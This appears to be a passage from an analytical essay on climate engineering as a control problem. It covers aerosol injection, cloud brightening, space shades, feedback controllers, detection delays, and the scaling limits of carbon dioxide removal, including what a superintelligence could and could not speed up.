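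Nine such bands fit between the poles, so an operator would have at most nine independent controls. The real number is smaller because a particle stays up for about a year and drifts through several bands. GLENS used four injection latitudes to control three quantities: the global average temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the temperature difference between the equator and the poles. It did not directly control regional outcomes such as summer heat in Spain or rain in India. A superintelligence could choose better latitudes and seasons for the releases, but it couldn't stop the air from mixing particles between bands.

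Strengthening the effect is also faster than weakening it. Extra flights can thicken the reflective layer within a month, but after flights stop, the effect takes about a year to fall to roughly a third.

Latitude matters most for the balance between hemispheres, which affects rainfall because the tropical rain belt shifts towards the warmer hemisphere. Waxman and colleagues estimate that a difference of 0.2 W/m² between the hemispheres would move the belt by 0.2 degrees of latitude, about 22 kilometres, and change monsoon rain by 0.7%. If the effect grows in proportion, a difference of 1 W/m² would move the belt more than 100 kilometres. A country at the edge of the belt could lose much of its rain even if the programme cooled the world as planned.

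### Brighter clouds over the sea

Marine cloud brightening works much lower in the atmosphere, on clouds over the ocean. Ships would spray fine droplets of seawater, which dry into salt grains that drift up into the clouds. Water condenses on each grain, so the same amount of water forms more, smaller droplets. Doubling the number of droplets increases their total surface area by 26%, which would raise the share of sunlight a cloud reflects from 50% to about 56%.

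Salt stays in the lower air for days rather than a year, so an operator could cool a chosen patch of ocean, such as the water over a coral reef in a heatwave, and stop when the heat passed. This gives much finer control than SAI in both space and time, but only where suitable clouds already exist. A wind of 7 metres per second would still carry the salt 600 kilometres in a day, and cooling one patch of sea can shift winds and rain elsewhere.

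By a rough calculation, doubling the droplets in a cloud raises its reflectivity by 6 percentage points, which reflects about 20 W/m² more under average sunlight of 340 W/m². Reflecting an extra 1% of all sunlight, or 3.4 W/m², would therefore require doubling the droplets over about 17% of the Earth's surface. Low, flat clouds of the right kind cover about a fifth of the surface, so the programme would need nearly all of them.

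Ship exhaust is the best evidence that adding particles can brighten clouds. Its sulfur leaves bright streaks in them, and Kebrich and colleagues note that cutting sulfur emissions from shipping added to recent warming. But the smaller droplets that make clouds brighter also evaporate more easily when dry air mixes in from above, so some clouds thin out and reflect less. Current models represent this poorly, for the same reason that clouds are the weak point of climate prediction generally. Deliberate tests have been tiny. Researchers have sprayed salt over the Great Barrier Reef, and Marcus reports that officials in Alameda, California, quickly stopped a 2024 trial on an old aircraft carrier after residents objected.

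### Shades in space

A shade in space would avoid the ozone and heating problems, since nothing would enter the stratosphere. The natural place for it is near the Lagrange point that Musk spoke of, about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun. Because the Sun appears as a disc in the sky, a shade there would cast a blurred shadow about 14,000 kilometres wide, slightly wider than the Earth. It would dim the whole planet, and nobody could aim it at one country.

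The astronomer Roger Angel published the best-known design in 2006. Trillions of thin transparent discs, each less than a metre across and weighing about a gram, would deflect 1.8% of the sunlight, roughly enough to cancel the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They would steer by tilting small mirrors against the pressure of sunlight. Angel estimated that the discs would have a total mass of 20 million tonnes and that the project would cost a few trillion dollars and take about 25 years. He proposed firing the discs from electromagnetic launchers in stacks of 800,000, then using ion engines to take them to the Lagrange point. Launching them all within ten years would mean firing a stack every 13 seconds.

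Musk's proposal would be on a similar scale. Dimming the Sun by 1% would take a Peru-sized shade directly in front of the Earth, but one of about 1.5 million square kilometres at the Lagrange point, because some of the light blocked there would have missed the planet anyway. At Angel's weight per unit of shading, the larger shade would weigh 11 million tonnes. A rocket that lifts 100 tonnes, roughly what SpaceX intends for its Starship, would have to fly 110,000 times, or 30 times a day for ten years, just to get the shade to low orbit. All the world's rockets together now launch a few thousand tonnes a year.

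That estimate assumes a film weighing a few grams per square metre. Satellites with computers, batteries and radiators are much heavier. SpaceX's current Starlink internet satellites weigh several kilograms per square metre of solar panel, so satellites with 1.5 million square kilometres of panels would weigh around 10 billion tonnes, more than five years of the world's steel production. The panels would also generate about 400 terawatts, twenty times humanity's current energy use, so such a shade makes sense only as a by-product of a space industry far larger than the entire economy on Earth.

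Low orbit is closer but much less efficient. A satellite at 550 kilometres spends only about 30% of its time between the Sun and the Earth, so the area needed for a 1% reduction in sunlight rises to 4.2 million square kilometres, about the size of the European Union. That would take about 42 billion satellites with 100 square metres of panel each. Landymore puts the number of Starlinks in orbit at nearly 9,000, which at that size would have less than one square kilometre of panel in total. Even 42 billion satellites would hardly cool the Earth if their panels were dark, because dark panels heat up in sunlight and radiate part of that heat down to the planet. By a rough calculation, this cancels most of the shading. The satellites would have to be mirrors that reflect the light away from the Earth, which conflicts with using it to power computers.

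## Adjusting a climate intervention by feedback, and how fast a controller could learn

Anyone who began reflecting sunlight would almost certainly get the dose wrong at first, because estimates of how much a tonne of SO2 cools the planet differ several-fold. Feedback could correct the dose year by year. Climate researchers have tried this in simulations, where it controls a few broad averages well. On the real Earth, its success would depend heavily on how long each correction takes to show an effect.

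### The yearly correction

Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues showed in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering* (2017) how to keep three temperature measures, the same ones GLENS controlled, at their 2020 levels. Carbon dioxide warms the north more than the south and the poles more than the tropics, and spraying only near the equator does not undo that pattern.

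The controller calculates each quantity as an average of surface temperature over the globe, with a different weight at each latitude ψ:

- *T*₀, the global mean, gives every place the same weight.
- *T*₁ uses the weight sin ψ, so it rises when the north warms more than the south.
- *T*₂ uses the weight (3 sin²ψ − 1)/2, so it rises when the poles warm more than the tropics.

To steer these, the controller can change the amount of SO2 released at 30° south, 15° south, 15° north and 30° north, about five kilometres above the bottom of the stratosphere. It goes through the same steps every simulated year:

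1. It starts from an advance estimate, which engineers call a feedforward. The model warms by about 0.06 °C a year without intervention, and one unit of optical depth (a measure of how much light the particle layer blocks) cools it by about 5.3 °C. So the optical depth has to grow by about 0.011 a year.
2. At the end of the year it subtracts each target from the measured value to get an error, *e*.
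3. It calculates a correction from the errors and adds it to the advance estimate.
4. It converts the total into tonnes of SO2 at each of the four latitudes for the following year.

The correction in step 3 follows a standard recipe from factory control, the proportional-integral rule. After year *j*, the correction for the next year is

correction = *k*ₚ × *e*ⱼ + *k*ᵢ × (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ⱼ)

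The first (proportional) term responds to the latest error, and the second (integral) term responds to the sum of all errors so far. The gains *k*ₚ and *k*ᵢ set how strongly the controller reacts. For global temperature, Kravitz and colleagues set both to 0.028 units of optical depth per degree. One unit reflects roughly 23 W/m², so each gain amounts to about 0.64 W/m² per degree.

Over 80 simulated years, the three quantities typically differed from their targets by 0.19, 0.06 and 0.04 °C, in a scenario that would otherwise have warmed the world by more than 4 °C. The corrections compensated for an error in the advance estimate, which called for a difference between the northern and southern particle layers that grew every year. After about the first 15 years, the simulation needed only a small, steady difference.

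The controller did less well on quantities that had no target. It used only annual averages, so summers came out too cool and winters too warm. Global rainfall also fell, as it did in GLENS. Kravitz and colleagues designed and tested the algorithm in the same climate model, so the test was easier than controlling the real climate would be. Earlier simulations, which dimmed the Sun instead of adding particles, are somewhat reassuring. In them, the same kind of algorithm met its targets in two different models, even though one response had opposite signs in the two.

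### A worked example with weak aerosol

A climate model with a single temperature for the whole planet is enough to show why the rule tolerates a bad model. Soldatenko and Yusupov (2017), in *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering*, give suitable numbers. A surplus of 7.6 W/m² lasting one year warms their planet by one degree, and each degree of warming makes it shed about 1.33 W/m² more heat. If *T* is the departure from the target temperature, then

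*T* next year = *T* + (*F* − *s* × *A* − 1.33 *T*) / 7.6

where *F* is the forcing from greenhouse gases, *A* is the amount of reflection the controller orders, and *s* is the true strength of the aerosol compared with what the controller assumes.

Suppose *F* is 2 W/m². A controller that relies on its model calls for 2 W/m² of reflection to hold the temperature steady. But the aerosol is 30% weaker than assumed, so *s* is 0.7, the actual reflection is only 1.4 W/m², and 0.6 W/m² of warming remains. The table shows how far above the target the temperature ends up, using Kravitz and colleagues' gains of 0.64.

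| Years since the start | No correction | Proportional term only | Both terms | Reflection ordered with both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 °C | 0.25 °C | 0.19 °C | 2.60 W/m² |
| 10 | 0.38 °C | 0.31 °C | 0.09 °C | 2.97 W/m² |
| 20 | 0.44 °C | 0.34 °C | −0.03 °C | 2.88 W/m² |
| 30 | 0.45 °C | 0.34 °C | 0.00 °C | 2.84 W/m² |

The proportional term alone can't close the gap, because it orders extra reflection only while there is an error. If the temperature reached the target, the extra reflection would stop and the warming would return. The integral term accumulates past error, so the order stops changing only when the error is zero. It settles at the correct dose of 2.86 W/m², which is 2 divided by 0.7, and the controller doesn't need an estimate of how weak the aerosol is.

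Because greenhouse gases would keep rising in practice, the rule would leave a small error. In the fastest-rising scenario that Soldatenko and Yusupov consider, the forcing grows by 0.071 W/m² a year. Aerosol that was 30% too weak would leave the planet 1.2 °C too warm after 80 years if nobody corrected the dose. With the rule, the temperature settles about 0.05 °C above the target.

In this toy model, raising both gains about twentyfold to correct the error faster makes the temperature swing back and forth by a growing amount each year. Noise would cause trouble at much smaller gains. If El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific) made one year 0.15 °C too hot, the original rule would add 0.19 W/m² of cooling. With gains twenty times larger, it would add 3.8 W/m², nearly enough to cancel a doubling of carbon dioxide, in response to a passing fluctuation.

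### How control lowers the value of long-range prediction

The same example shows how much a better model would help. Without correction, the errors over 30 years add up to 11.4 degree-years, where one degree-year is an error of one degree lasting one year. With both terms of the rule, they add up to about 1.8 degree-years, counting years that were too cool as well as too warm. Knowing the aerosol's true strength from the start would therefore avoid 11.4 degree-years of error for a planner who had to choose one dose and keep it, but only about 1.8 for a planner who could correct the dose every year.

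The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen argue in *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021) that people who can adjust as they go often benefit more from good short-range forecasts than from good long-range ones, even when the distant future is very uncertain. If this applies to the climate, Hubert Lamb's demand for a century of proven forecasts before anyone intervened was too strict, at least for global temperature. The argument is weaker where mistakes are hard to undo. For example, a controller that notices too late that an ice sheet has begun to collapse can't restore it by adjusting next year's flights.

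*Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (Cavraro, 2024) makes a similar case about climate policy as a whole. Planners often rely on models that combine the economy and the climate and are run once, from the present to the end of the century. For a world that continues roughly on past trends, three well-known models produced energy mixes in which coal supplied 235, 431 and 510 exajoules. Cavraro attributes such gaps to errors in the models, which go uncorrected when a plan runs without measurements. He recommends model predictive control, which means calculating a plan for many years, carrying out only its first step, measuring what happened, and then calculating a new plan. Unlike the proportional-integral rule, this method can account in advance for limits and trade-offs, such as a shortage of aircraft five years from now.

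A superintelligence could run this more elaborate procedure, but it would gain little in controlling global temperature. The simple rule already keeps the simulated global mean within about 0.2 °C of its target, and some of the remaining deviation is natural fluctuation that no controller could cancel without predicting it. A superintelligence would have more room for improvement on targets that the simple rule ignores.

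### Learning to control the climate by trial and error

*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, a long 2019 survey, briefly discusses these harder problems in a passage on engineering a planetary control system. It quotes MacMartin and Kravitz, two of the researchers behind the feedback algorithm, who call deployment "one of the most critical engineering design and control challenges ever considered". The survey proposes using neural networks and Bayesian statistics to learn quickly how the climate responds, and reinforcement learning to decide where and when to release particles. A reinforcement learning program tries actions and gradually learns to choose the ones that score well.

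*Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold, 2019) describes a program that would choose once a year how much aerosol to put into each of 73 bands of latitude, with ten possible amounts per band. That gives 10⁷³ possible combinations, so the paper proposes splitting the calculation into parts. The program would practise for ten simulated years at a time, and its score would depend on the place with the largest combined change in rainfall and temperature since pre-industrial times.

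Practice of this kind takes many simulated years, and the climate model they chose needs about 15 hours to simulate one year on an ordinary processor. They planned to train a neural network on 2,000 of the model's outputs so that it could predict the next year in milliseconds, and then to check the resulting policies in the full model. Their paper is a proposal and reports no trained controller.

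Scoring a policy by its worst grid cell, as they suggest, would partly reward luck, because in any real year some of the 7,008 cells will have freak weather unrelated to the aerosol. Averaging over many simulated runs would solve this in training, but a controller of the real Earth would have only one run.

Winds mix the atmosphere, so a controller could adjust at most about nine bands independently. With nine controls or fewer, it would have to manage temperature and rainfall in each of 7,008 cells, which is about 14,000 quantities. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* states that preserving every relevant feature of the climate everywhere is most likely impossible. Even a superintelligence could only find the best available compromise.

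*Seasonal Injection Strategies* proposes another control, varying the releases with the season. This might reduce the cool summers and warm winters that Kravitz and colleagues found, but it probably adds only limited control. If particles last about a year, varying the release rate smoothly between zero and twice its average over the seasons would make the layer only about 16% thicker or thinner than average. The season should matter more at high latitudes, where the particles come down sooner.

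### How long an effect takes to show

A feedback controller can correct only the errors it can detect, and the climate's internal variability hides many of them. Scientific American's *Geoengineering to Block Sunlight Cooling Effects Could Prove Difficult to Measure* compares the problem to following a friend's voice in a crowded bar.

The effect of a larger intervention can be measured sooner, as a rough calculation shows. The global mean temperature varies by about 0.1 °C from year to year. If each year's fluctuation were independent, the average over *n* years would be uncertain by about 0.2/√*n* degrees at the 95% level. Measuring a cooling of 0.1 °C to within a quarter, or 0.025 °C, would then take 64 years. The time needed falls with the square of the cooling, so measuring a cooling of 0.5 °C with the same relative precision would take less than three years. The real wait would be longer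 in both cases, because one warm year tends to follow another, the ocean responds slowly, and nobody knows exactly what the temperature would have been without the intervention.

Regional effects are harder to detect. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, asked how long it would take to tell apart five ways of cooling the planet. All five started in 2035 and aimed to reduce global warming from 1.5 °C to 1.0 °C over ten years. One released particles at the equator, and three released them at 15, 30 or 60 degrees both north and south. The fifth used several latitudes and adjusted its releases by feedback, as Kravitz and colleagues' algorithm does.

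The researchers had three simulations of each strategy, all from one climate model. They trained a simple statistical classifier on two of the three, then used it to identify the strategy in the third from a single year's data on temperature, rainfall and sea ice. Leaving out each simulation in turn gave 15 cases for every calendar year. Guessing would get three right on average.

With both global and regional data, the classifier became reliably better than chance in 2043, eight years after the start, and got 13 of the 15 right in its best year. With global data alone, this took until 2049. Global temperature alone never worked, as expected, since every strategy aims for the same global temperature. Among the single-region measures, rainfall did somewhat better than temperature, even though it varies more from year to year.

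Petchetti and Visioni cite earlier studies of easier questions, which took less time to answer. In one, about five years was enough to tell without error whether anyone was cooling the planet at all. In another, about two years was enough to tell which of seven latitudes an uncoordinated actor was using.

The wait of 8 to 14 years is partly due to the test's design. The cooling grew over the first ten years, so the signal was weak early on. The classifier also judged each year separately, whereas a real observer would pool all the years so far. In other ways the test was too easy. The classifier already had complete examples of all five strategies from the same climate model, and no such examples exist for the real Earth.

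Finding out which strategy is in use is also easier than finding out which is best. A controller that tried the five strategies in turn, for a decade each, would need half a century to compare them. Differences that take this long to detect can still matter. Small differences in temperature may not, but a monsoon that is 5% weaker could be hard to distinguish from normal variation for many years, while farmers lost part of their harvest in most of them.

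### Whether a test amounts to deployment

These delays led some climate scientists to argue in 2010 that nobody could test SAI without carrying it out. A test in clean air could not show how large the droplets would grow in a permanent layer, and the climate's response to a small test would be too small to distinguish from natural variability. The Kasatochi volcano in 2008 and Sarychev in 2009 each put between one and two million tonnes of SO2 into the stratosphere, and neither had a measurable effect on the climate. An informative test would need something like 5 million tonnes of SO2 a year for a decade, which could already reduce the summer rains of Africa and Asia.

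MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied that operators could learn something useful from a smaller programme if they varied it on purpose. A steady, weak cooling is hard to separate from natural drift. If operators switch the cooling on and off on a known schedule, statisticians can look for changes in temperature and rain that follow the same schedule. Control engineers use such probing signals to learn how an unfamiliar machine behaves.

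One study examined how much operators could learn from a test by running twelve 500-year climate simulations, in each of which the Sun's strength rose and fell in a regular cycle lasting between 2 and 64 years. It concluded that a ten-year test using about a tenth of the forcing of doubled carbon dioxide could give operators 90% confidence that the true warming from a doubling, measured while carbon dioxide was still rising, was no more than 1.5 °C above their estimate. That would rule out much greater warming, but the margin is wide when the estimate itself is around 2 °C. Knowing the response to within 25% would take several decades, even with swings of 1 W/m², and regional rainfall would take longer still.

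The two sides disagree less than it seems. A tenth of the forcing from doubled CO2 is about 0.4 W/m². By Kebrich and colleagues' figure of 8 million tonnes of SO2 a year for each W/m², that would take about 3 million tonnes a year, compared with the 5 million that the critics regarded as deployment. MacMynowski and colleagues agree that such a test could accurately be called a "sub-scale deployment". Their study does not address the first objection, because they dimmed a simulated Sun and did not model how droplets would grow in a permanent layer.

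### What would shorten the wait

Probing signals speed up learning, but they work best for the parts of the climate that respond within a few years. MacMynowski and colleagues point out that these include clouds, water vapour and snow, which cause much of the uncertainty about warming this century. Probing would not reveal slow changes in ocean circulation. It can also exaggerate the effect of cooling on rainfall. Land cools faster than the sea, and the contrast between them drives the monsoon, so a quick pulse of cooling disturbs rain much more than lasting cooling does. In their model, a two-year cycle changed Indian rainfall up to seven times as much, per degree of global cooling, as a long programme would. An operator who assumed that a long programme would have the same effect as the test would greatly overestimate the threat to the monsoon. Estimates based on volcanic eruptions have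 the same problem.

SAI is also poorly suited to sending such signals. The particles stay up for about a year, so if releases rose and fell smoothly over a four-year cycle, the particle layer would vary by only about half as much as the releases, in percentage terms.

Better statistics would help too, and a superintelligence should be good at them. Adding regional data to global data moved Petchetti and Visioni's date from 2049 to 2043. Changing one setting in the classifier moved it to 2039, although a gain from tuning on so few simulations may not last. Explaining the noise would probably help more, because the wait in the calculation above depends on the square of the variability. If a better model of El Niño and other natural fluctuations could account for half of the year-to-year swings in global temperature, the 64-year wait would fall to 16 years. The gain would be smaller for regional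 rainfall, which depends much more on weather that nobody can predict or reconstruct so well.

The largest improvement comes from measuring something that responds faster than temperature. For more than two decades, satellites have measured the sunlight that the Earth reflects, and its global annual average varies by only a few tenths of a watt per square metre from one year to the next. In the worked example, aerosol that is 30% too weak leaves a shortfall of 0.6 W/m². Monthly measurements of reflected sunlight and direct measurements of the particle layer could reveal this shortfall within a year or two. If the controller then corrected its estimate of the aerosol's strength, the temperature error would peak at about 0.14 °C instead of 0.19 °C and would add up to 0.9 degree-years instead of 1.8.

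This partly answers the objection about droplets. An operator who increased the dose in steps could measure the droplets' size and how much light they reflected at each step, and could stop if they were growing too much. The operator would still be learning from a deployment, but a small one that could end within a few years. Ozone and stratospheric temperature also respond within months or a few years. The operator could learn little about rain in the Sahel from measuring reflected sunlight, though, because two programmes that reflect the same amount can move the rain belts differently.

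Training in simulation saves time in a different way. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* describes a study that used a climate emulator to find plausible values for nine uncertain properties of aerosols, which took 350 runs of the climate model instead of more than 100,000. With a similar speedup, a controller could practise on thousands of simulated Earths, discard strategies that failed on many of them, and work out which measurement would best separate the remaining possibilities. It could also prepare a plan for each possible Earth and switch plans as evidence came in.

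None of that would show which simulated Earth is most like the real one. If all the models are wrong about how tropical rain responds to a warmer stratosphere, finding out would take several years of observed monsoons, probably a decade or more, and a superintelligent system could not shorten that wait by thinking faster.

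## Removing carbon dioxide with machines

Even a perfectly tuned layer of particles would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so an operator might have to keep the aircraft flying for centuries. Controlling the climate, rather than only masking its warming, also requires controlling carbon dioxide. Crawford wants people to be able to raise and lower its concentration at will. Burning coal easily raises it, but today's industry is far from able to lower it at a useful speed.

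### How much there is to remove

Each part per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes. Arizona State University's *The key role of negative emissions in balancing the World’s carbon budget* (2020) gives the concentration as just over 415 ppm, compared with about 280 ppm in the warm periods of the past million years and 180 ppm in the ice ages. Since then it has risen by roughly 2.5 ppm a year, to about 430 ppm. Lowering it to 350 ppm, the target James Hansen and others proposed in 2008, would require removing 80 ppm, or about 620 billion tonnes, which is more than 15 years of current emissions.

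The machines would probably have to remove more than that, because the ocean and land would release some of the carbon dioxide they have absorbed as the concentration in the air fell. By Crawford's count, people emitted 33 billion tonnes a year in the 2000s. Of that, 14 billion stayed in the air, and plants and seawater took up the rest. If the exchange worked equally well in reverse, lowering the air's content by 14 tonnes would mean removing 33, and the total would come to about 1,500 billion tonnes. I would treat this as a cautious upper estimate, because the deep ocean has not yet adjusted to today's concentration and would keep absorbing carbon dioxide for decades after emissions stopped.

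At 10 billion tonnes a year, the job would take 60 to 150 years, and it could start only once emissions had stopped. With emissions still at 40 billion tonnes a year, the same machines would only slow the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide.

Removal also changes the climate slowly. Removing ten billion tonnes of CO2 lowers the concentration by at most 1.3 ppm, which reduces the forcing by less than 0.02 W/m². An aircraft fleet could reduce the forcing by the same amount with about 140,000 tonnes of SO2. An operator with both tools would use removal to set the climate's long-term baseline and reflected sunlight for quicker corrections.

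### Direct air capture, step by step

Direct air capture uses chemicals to filter carbon dioxide out of ordinary air. Van der Spek, Bardow and colleagues (2025), who reviewed more than 800 publications on it, describe the most mature version, which works in a cycle:

1. Fans blow air through a solid filter coated with amines, compounds that bind carbon dioxide but hardly touch nitrogen or oxygen.
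2. When the filter has taken up enough, the operator closes the chamber and pumps out the air, to less than a third of atmospheric pressure.
3. The operator heats the filter to between 80 and 120 °C, and it releases nearly pure carbon dioxide.
4. Compressors squeeze the gas for transport and burial.
5. The filter cools before air enters again, because oxygen damages hot amines.

Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy this takes. To extract one mole of a gas that makes up a fraction *x* of a mixture, any machine needs at least

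*W* = *R* × *T* × ln(1/*x*)

where *R* is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 25 °C and 430 ppm, *W* is about 19 kilojoules per mole, or 120 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per tonne. Crawford puts the theoretical minimum at 180 kWh, which is about what results if the calculation also includes compressing the gas for burial. Because of the logarithm, thin air is less of a handicap than it looks. Chimney gas that contains 12% carbon dioxide is 280 times richer than air, yet the minimum for separating it is still about a quarter as large.

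Real machines need far more. Van der Spek and colleagues found a median of 9 gigajoules of heat and 0.8 gigajoules of electricity per tonne in studies of solid filters, a total of about 2,700 kWh, or 15 times the minimum. The comparison is a little unfair, because heat at 100 °C is cheaper than electricity and a heat pump could supply it with perhaps a third as much electrical energy. Only 1.6 to 2.7 gigajoules of the heat goes into freeing the carbon dioxide. Most of the rest warms the filter and drives off water it picked up from the air.

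A filter material that did not take up water could therefore save a great deal, and a superintelligence might be good at finding one. But it would soon need a laboratory, because van der Spek and colleagues note that only about three amine materials have enough published measurements for detailed modelling. They also note that no other class of material has proved much better under real conditions.

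Operating experience is limited. The Swiss company Climeworks designed its Orca plant in Iceland to remove 3,000 tonnes a year. It removed 487 tonnes in 2022, while engineers fixed mechanical faults, and about 1,000 in 2023. Occidental Petroleum's Stratos plant in Texas has a planned capacity of 500,000 tonnes a year, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Direct Air Capture*.

*Costs and potentials* (Fuss, Lunstrum and colleagues, 2026) estimates that removing carbon dioxide with machines costs $400 to $2,500 per tonne today, and would cost perhaps $100 to $600 once the industry removes billions of tonnes a year. Even at the lower range, removing 10 billion tonnes a year would cost $1–6 trillion annually. These figures are for gross removal, which doesn't subtract the emissions from building and running a plant. Published estimates of net removal range from 23% to 90% of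 the gross amount, depending largely on where the energy comes from.

### Where the carbon dioxide would go

Operators inject compressed carbon dioxide into porous rock a kilometre or more underground, beneath a layer that seals it in. Oil companies have pumped the gas underground for decades, and Fuss and colleagues rate the risk of leaks as very low. But operators at an Illinois plant that buries carbon dioxide from ethanol production stopped injecting in October 2024 after detecting fluid moving in the reservoir, and did not resume until September 2025.

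Storage capacity could become a constraint. Fuss and colleagues put the theoretical total at 10,000 billion tonnes or more, but estimate that perhaps 1,000 billion is usable. That would cover the 620 billion tonnes needed to reach 350 ppm if the ocean and land gave nothing back, but not 1,500 billion. Better geological surveys, which a superintelligence could help with, might raise the usable share. Handling the carbon dioxide would also be an enormous task. Ten billion tonnes of it, compressed, occupies roughly 14 cubic kilometres, about two and a half times the volume of crude oil the world produces in a year.

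### Rock dust and seawater

Enhanced rock weathering removes carbon dioxide without fans or underground burial. Farmers spread crushed basalt on their fields, where it slowly reacts with carbon dioxide dissolved in rain. The reaction forms bicarbonate, which rivers carry to the sea, where it can stay for thousands of years. A tonne of basalt can take up about 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide by the time it has fully reacted.

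Rock weathers more slowly in fields than in laboratories. In a four-year trial on maize and soybean land in Illinois, published in 2024, David Beerling and colleagues spread 50 tonnes of basalt per hectare each year. Crop yields rose by 12–16%, and the researchers estimated that the basalt could remove about 10.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare over the four years, a sixth of what it could eventually absorb. They inferred the removal from the calcium and magnesium that the basalt had lost and did not track the carbon to the sea. Fuss and colleagues warn that soils and groundwater can release a significant part of it on the way.

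Companies have since spread rock over larger areas. Smith, Grassi and colleagues (2026) report in *Current levels of CDR* that projects spread about 50,000 tonnes of basalt in India and 48,000 tonnes in Brazil. They could verify only 3,800 tonnes of removal from all weathering projects in 2025, although the rock will keep reacting for years. Removing 10 billion tonnes a year this way would take about 33 billion tonnes of basalt, nearly four times the world's coal output. Fuss and colleagues cite a sustainable limit of about 0.7 billion tonnes of removal a year.

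Ocean alkalinity enhancement applies similar chemistry at sea. Ships or coastal plants add alkaline material, which turns carbon dioxide already dissolved in the water into bicarbonate, and the surface water then absorbs more from the air. This also makes the treated water less acidic. But the uptake happens gradually across a wide area, so operators calculate most of it with ocean models instead of measuring it. Estimates of its potential range from under 1 billion to 100 billion tonnes a year, mainly because knowledge is still limited. In 2025, alkalinity projects, together with machines that extract carbon dioxide from seawater, removed about 4,000 tonnes.

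### How many doublings

Waxman and colleagues estimate that novel methods can remove about 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That capacity would have to double between 18 and 19 times to match emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year. Smith and colleagues' newer count is 20 times higher, at 2.04 million tonnes in 2025, but only 1,500 tonnes of that came from direct air capture with storage, which uses machines to filter carbon dioxide from the air. Biochar, a charcoal made from plant material, accounted for 1.46 million tonnes, and bioenergy plants that bury their carbon dioxide accounted for another 0.51 million. New forests, which Smith and colleagues count separately, remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year.

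| Starting point | Tonnes a year | Doublings to 40 billion tonnes | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All novel methods, 2025 | 2.04 million | 14.3 | 29 years | 7 years |
| Waxman and colleagues' figure | 100,000 | 18.6 | 37 years | 9 years |
| Direct air capture with storage, 2025 | 1,500 | 24.7 | 49 years | 12 years |

Stopping at 10 billion tonnes would save two doublings in each row.

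*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) gives recent average growth of 40% a year for novel methods, which means doubling about every two years. But growth has slowed. The rise from 1.4 million tonnes in 2023 to 2.04 million in 2025 implies a doubling time of nearly four years.

I don't put much weight on an apparent precedent for a six-month doubling, Smith and colleagues' calculation that direct air capture with storage grew 18-fold between 2023 and 2025. Their calculation implies that Orca stored only about 80 tonnes in 2023, but the company reported 1,000 tonnes, according to Van der Spek and colleagues. By the company's figure, removal grew by only half in two years. Either way, two plants in Iceland did nearly all of the removal.

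Past projections for the industry have also been far too high. An earlier edition of the same assessment projected over 11 million tonnes a year by 2025. Much of the shortfall came from a project to collect carbon dioxide from 30 ethanol plants in the American Midwest. Its developers suspended pipeline construction until 2028 because of local opposition, a problem that better capture technology would not have solved.

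Finding enough energy gets harder as the carbon removal industry grows. The next table compares the power needed to remove 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year with the 20 TW that humanity now uses.

| Energy per tonne | Power needed | Share of world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 180 kWh (theoretical minimum) | 0.2 TW | 1% |
| 1,600 kWh (Crawford's low figure for today) | 1.8 TW | 9% |
| 2,700 kWh (median for solid filters) | 3.1 TW | 16% |
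| 4,400 kWh (Crawford's high figure for today) | 5.0 TW | 25% |

At the median, the last doubling, from 5 to 10 billion tonnes, would need about 1,500 gigawatts of new power supply. The world installed roughly 600 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, which deliver less than 120 gigawatts on average because of night and cloud. Doubling in six months would therefore mean adding about 13 years' worth of panels at the 2024 rate. Growth that fast is hard to imagine unless the energy industry speeds up as much as the capture industry does.

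### Machines built atom by atom

Some nanotechnologists think molecular manufacturing could lift these limits. They envisage tiny machines that would assemble products atom by atom, including more such machines, so that factories could multiply quickly and cheaply. The engineer Eric Drexler, who did most to popularise the idea, argued in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) that people with this technology could build both the capture devices and the solar arrays to power them.

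Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology theorist, has designed machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The Foresight Institute's *Rob Freitas has a new paper up* summarises his first design, from 2010. It calls for 143 billion "diamond trees" of 20 kilograms each, which would cover 0.1% of the planet, generate 28.6 TW of solar power, and turn carbon dioxide into solid diamond. Once in place, they would clean the air in about 30 years. Peter (2010), in *Diamond Trees for Carbon Sequestration*, liked the plan but thought its forecast for solar power too optimistic. That objection is weaker now, since Crawford reports that solar prices have fallen 90% since 2010.

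Freitas's 2015 proposal, *The Nanofactory Solution to Global Climate Change*, would use nanofactories to mass-produce molecular filters for a worldwide network of solar-powered capture plants, which would remove about 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. He estimated the cost at $2.7 trillion a year for ten years of construction, then $0.9 trillion a year for upkeep, which is about $18 per tonne removed.

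All of this assumes nanofactories, but nobody has built one or shown that general-purpose atom-by-atom assembly works at an industrial scale. Nobody has shown, either, that such filters would last for years in air full of dust, moisture and oxygen, which already wear out today's cruder filters. The cost estimates depend on both assumptions, so I would read the $18 as a target. Living cells do build molecular machinery that captures carbon dioxide and copies itself, so others look to plants and algae instead.

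If the machines worked perfectly, energy would be a modest problem. Removing 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at 180 kWh per tonne would take about 1 TW, or 5% of world energy use.

Moving enough air would be harder. A cubic metre of air holds less than a gram of carbon dioxide, so a plant that catches half of it has to process about 2.5 million cubic metres per tonne. With air moving through the filters at 2 metres per second, removing 10 billion tonnes a year would take a wall of filters 10 metres high and 40,000 kilometres long, enough to circle the equator. Freitas's 50 billion tonnes would take five such walls. Filters that caught all the carbon dioxide would halve the length, and shortening it further would require faster air or taller walls. The plants would also have to stand far enough apart for the wind to bring each one fresh air.

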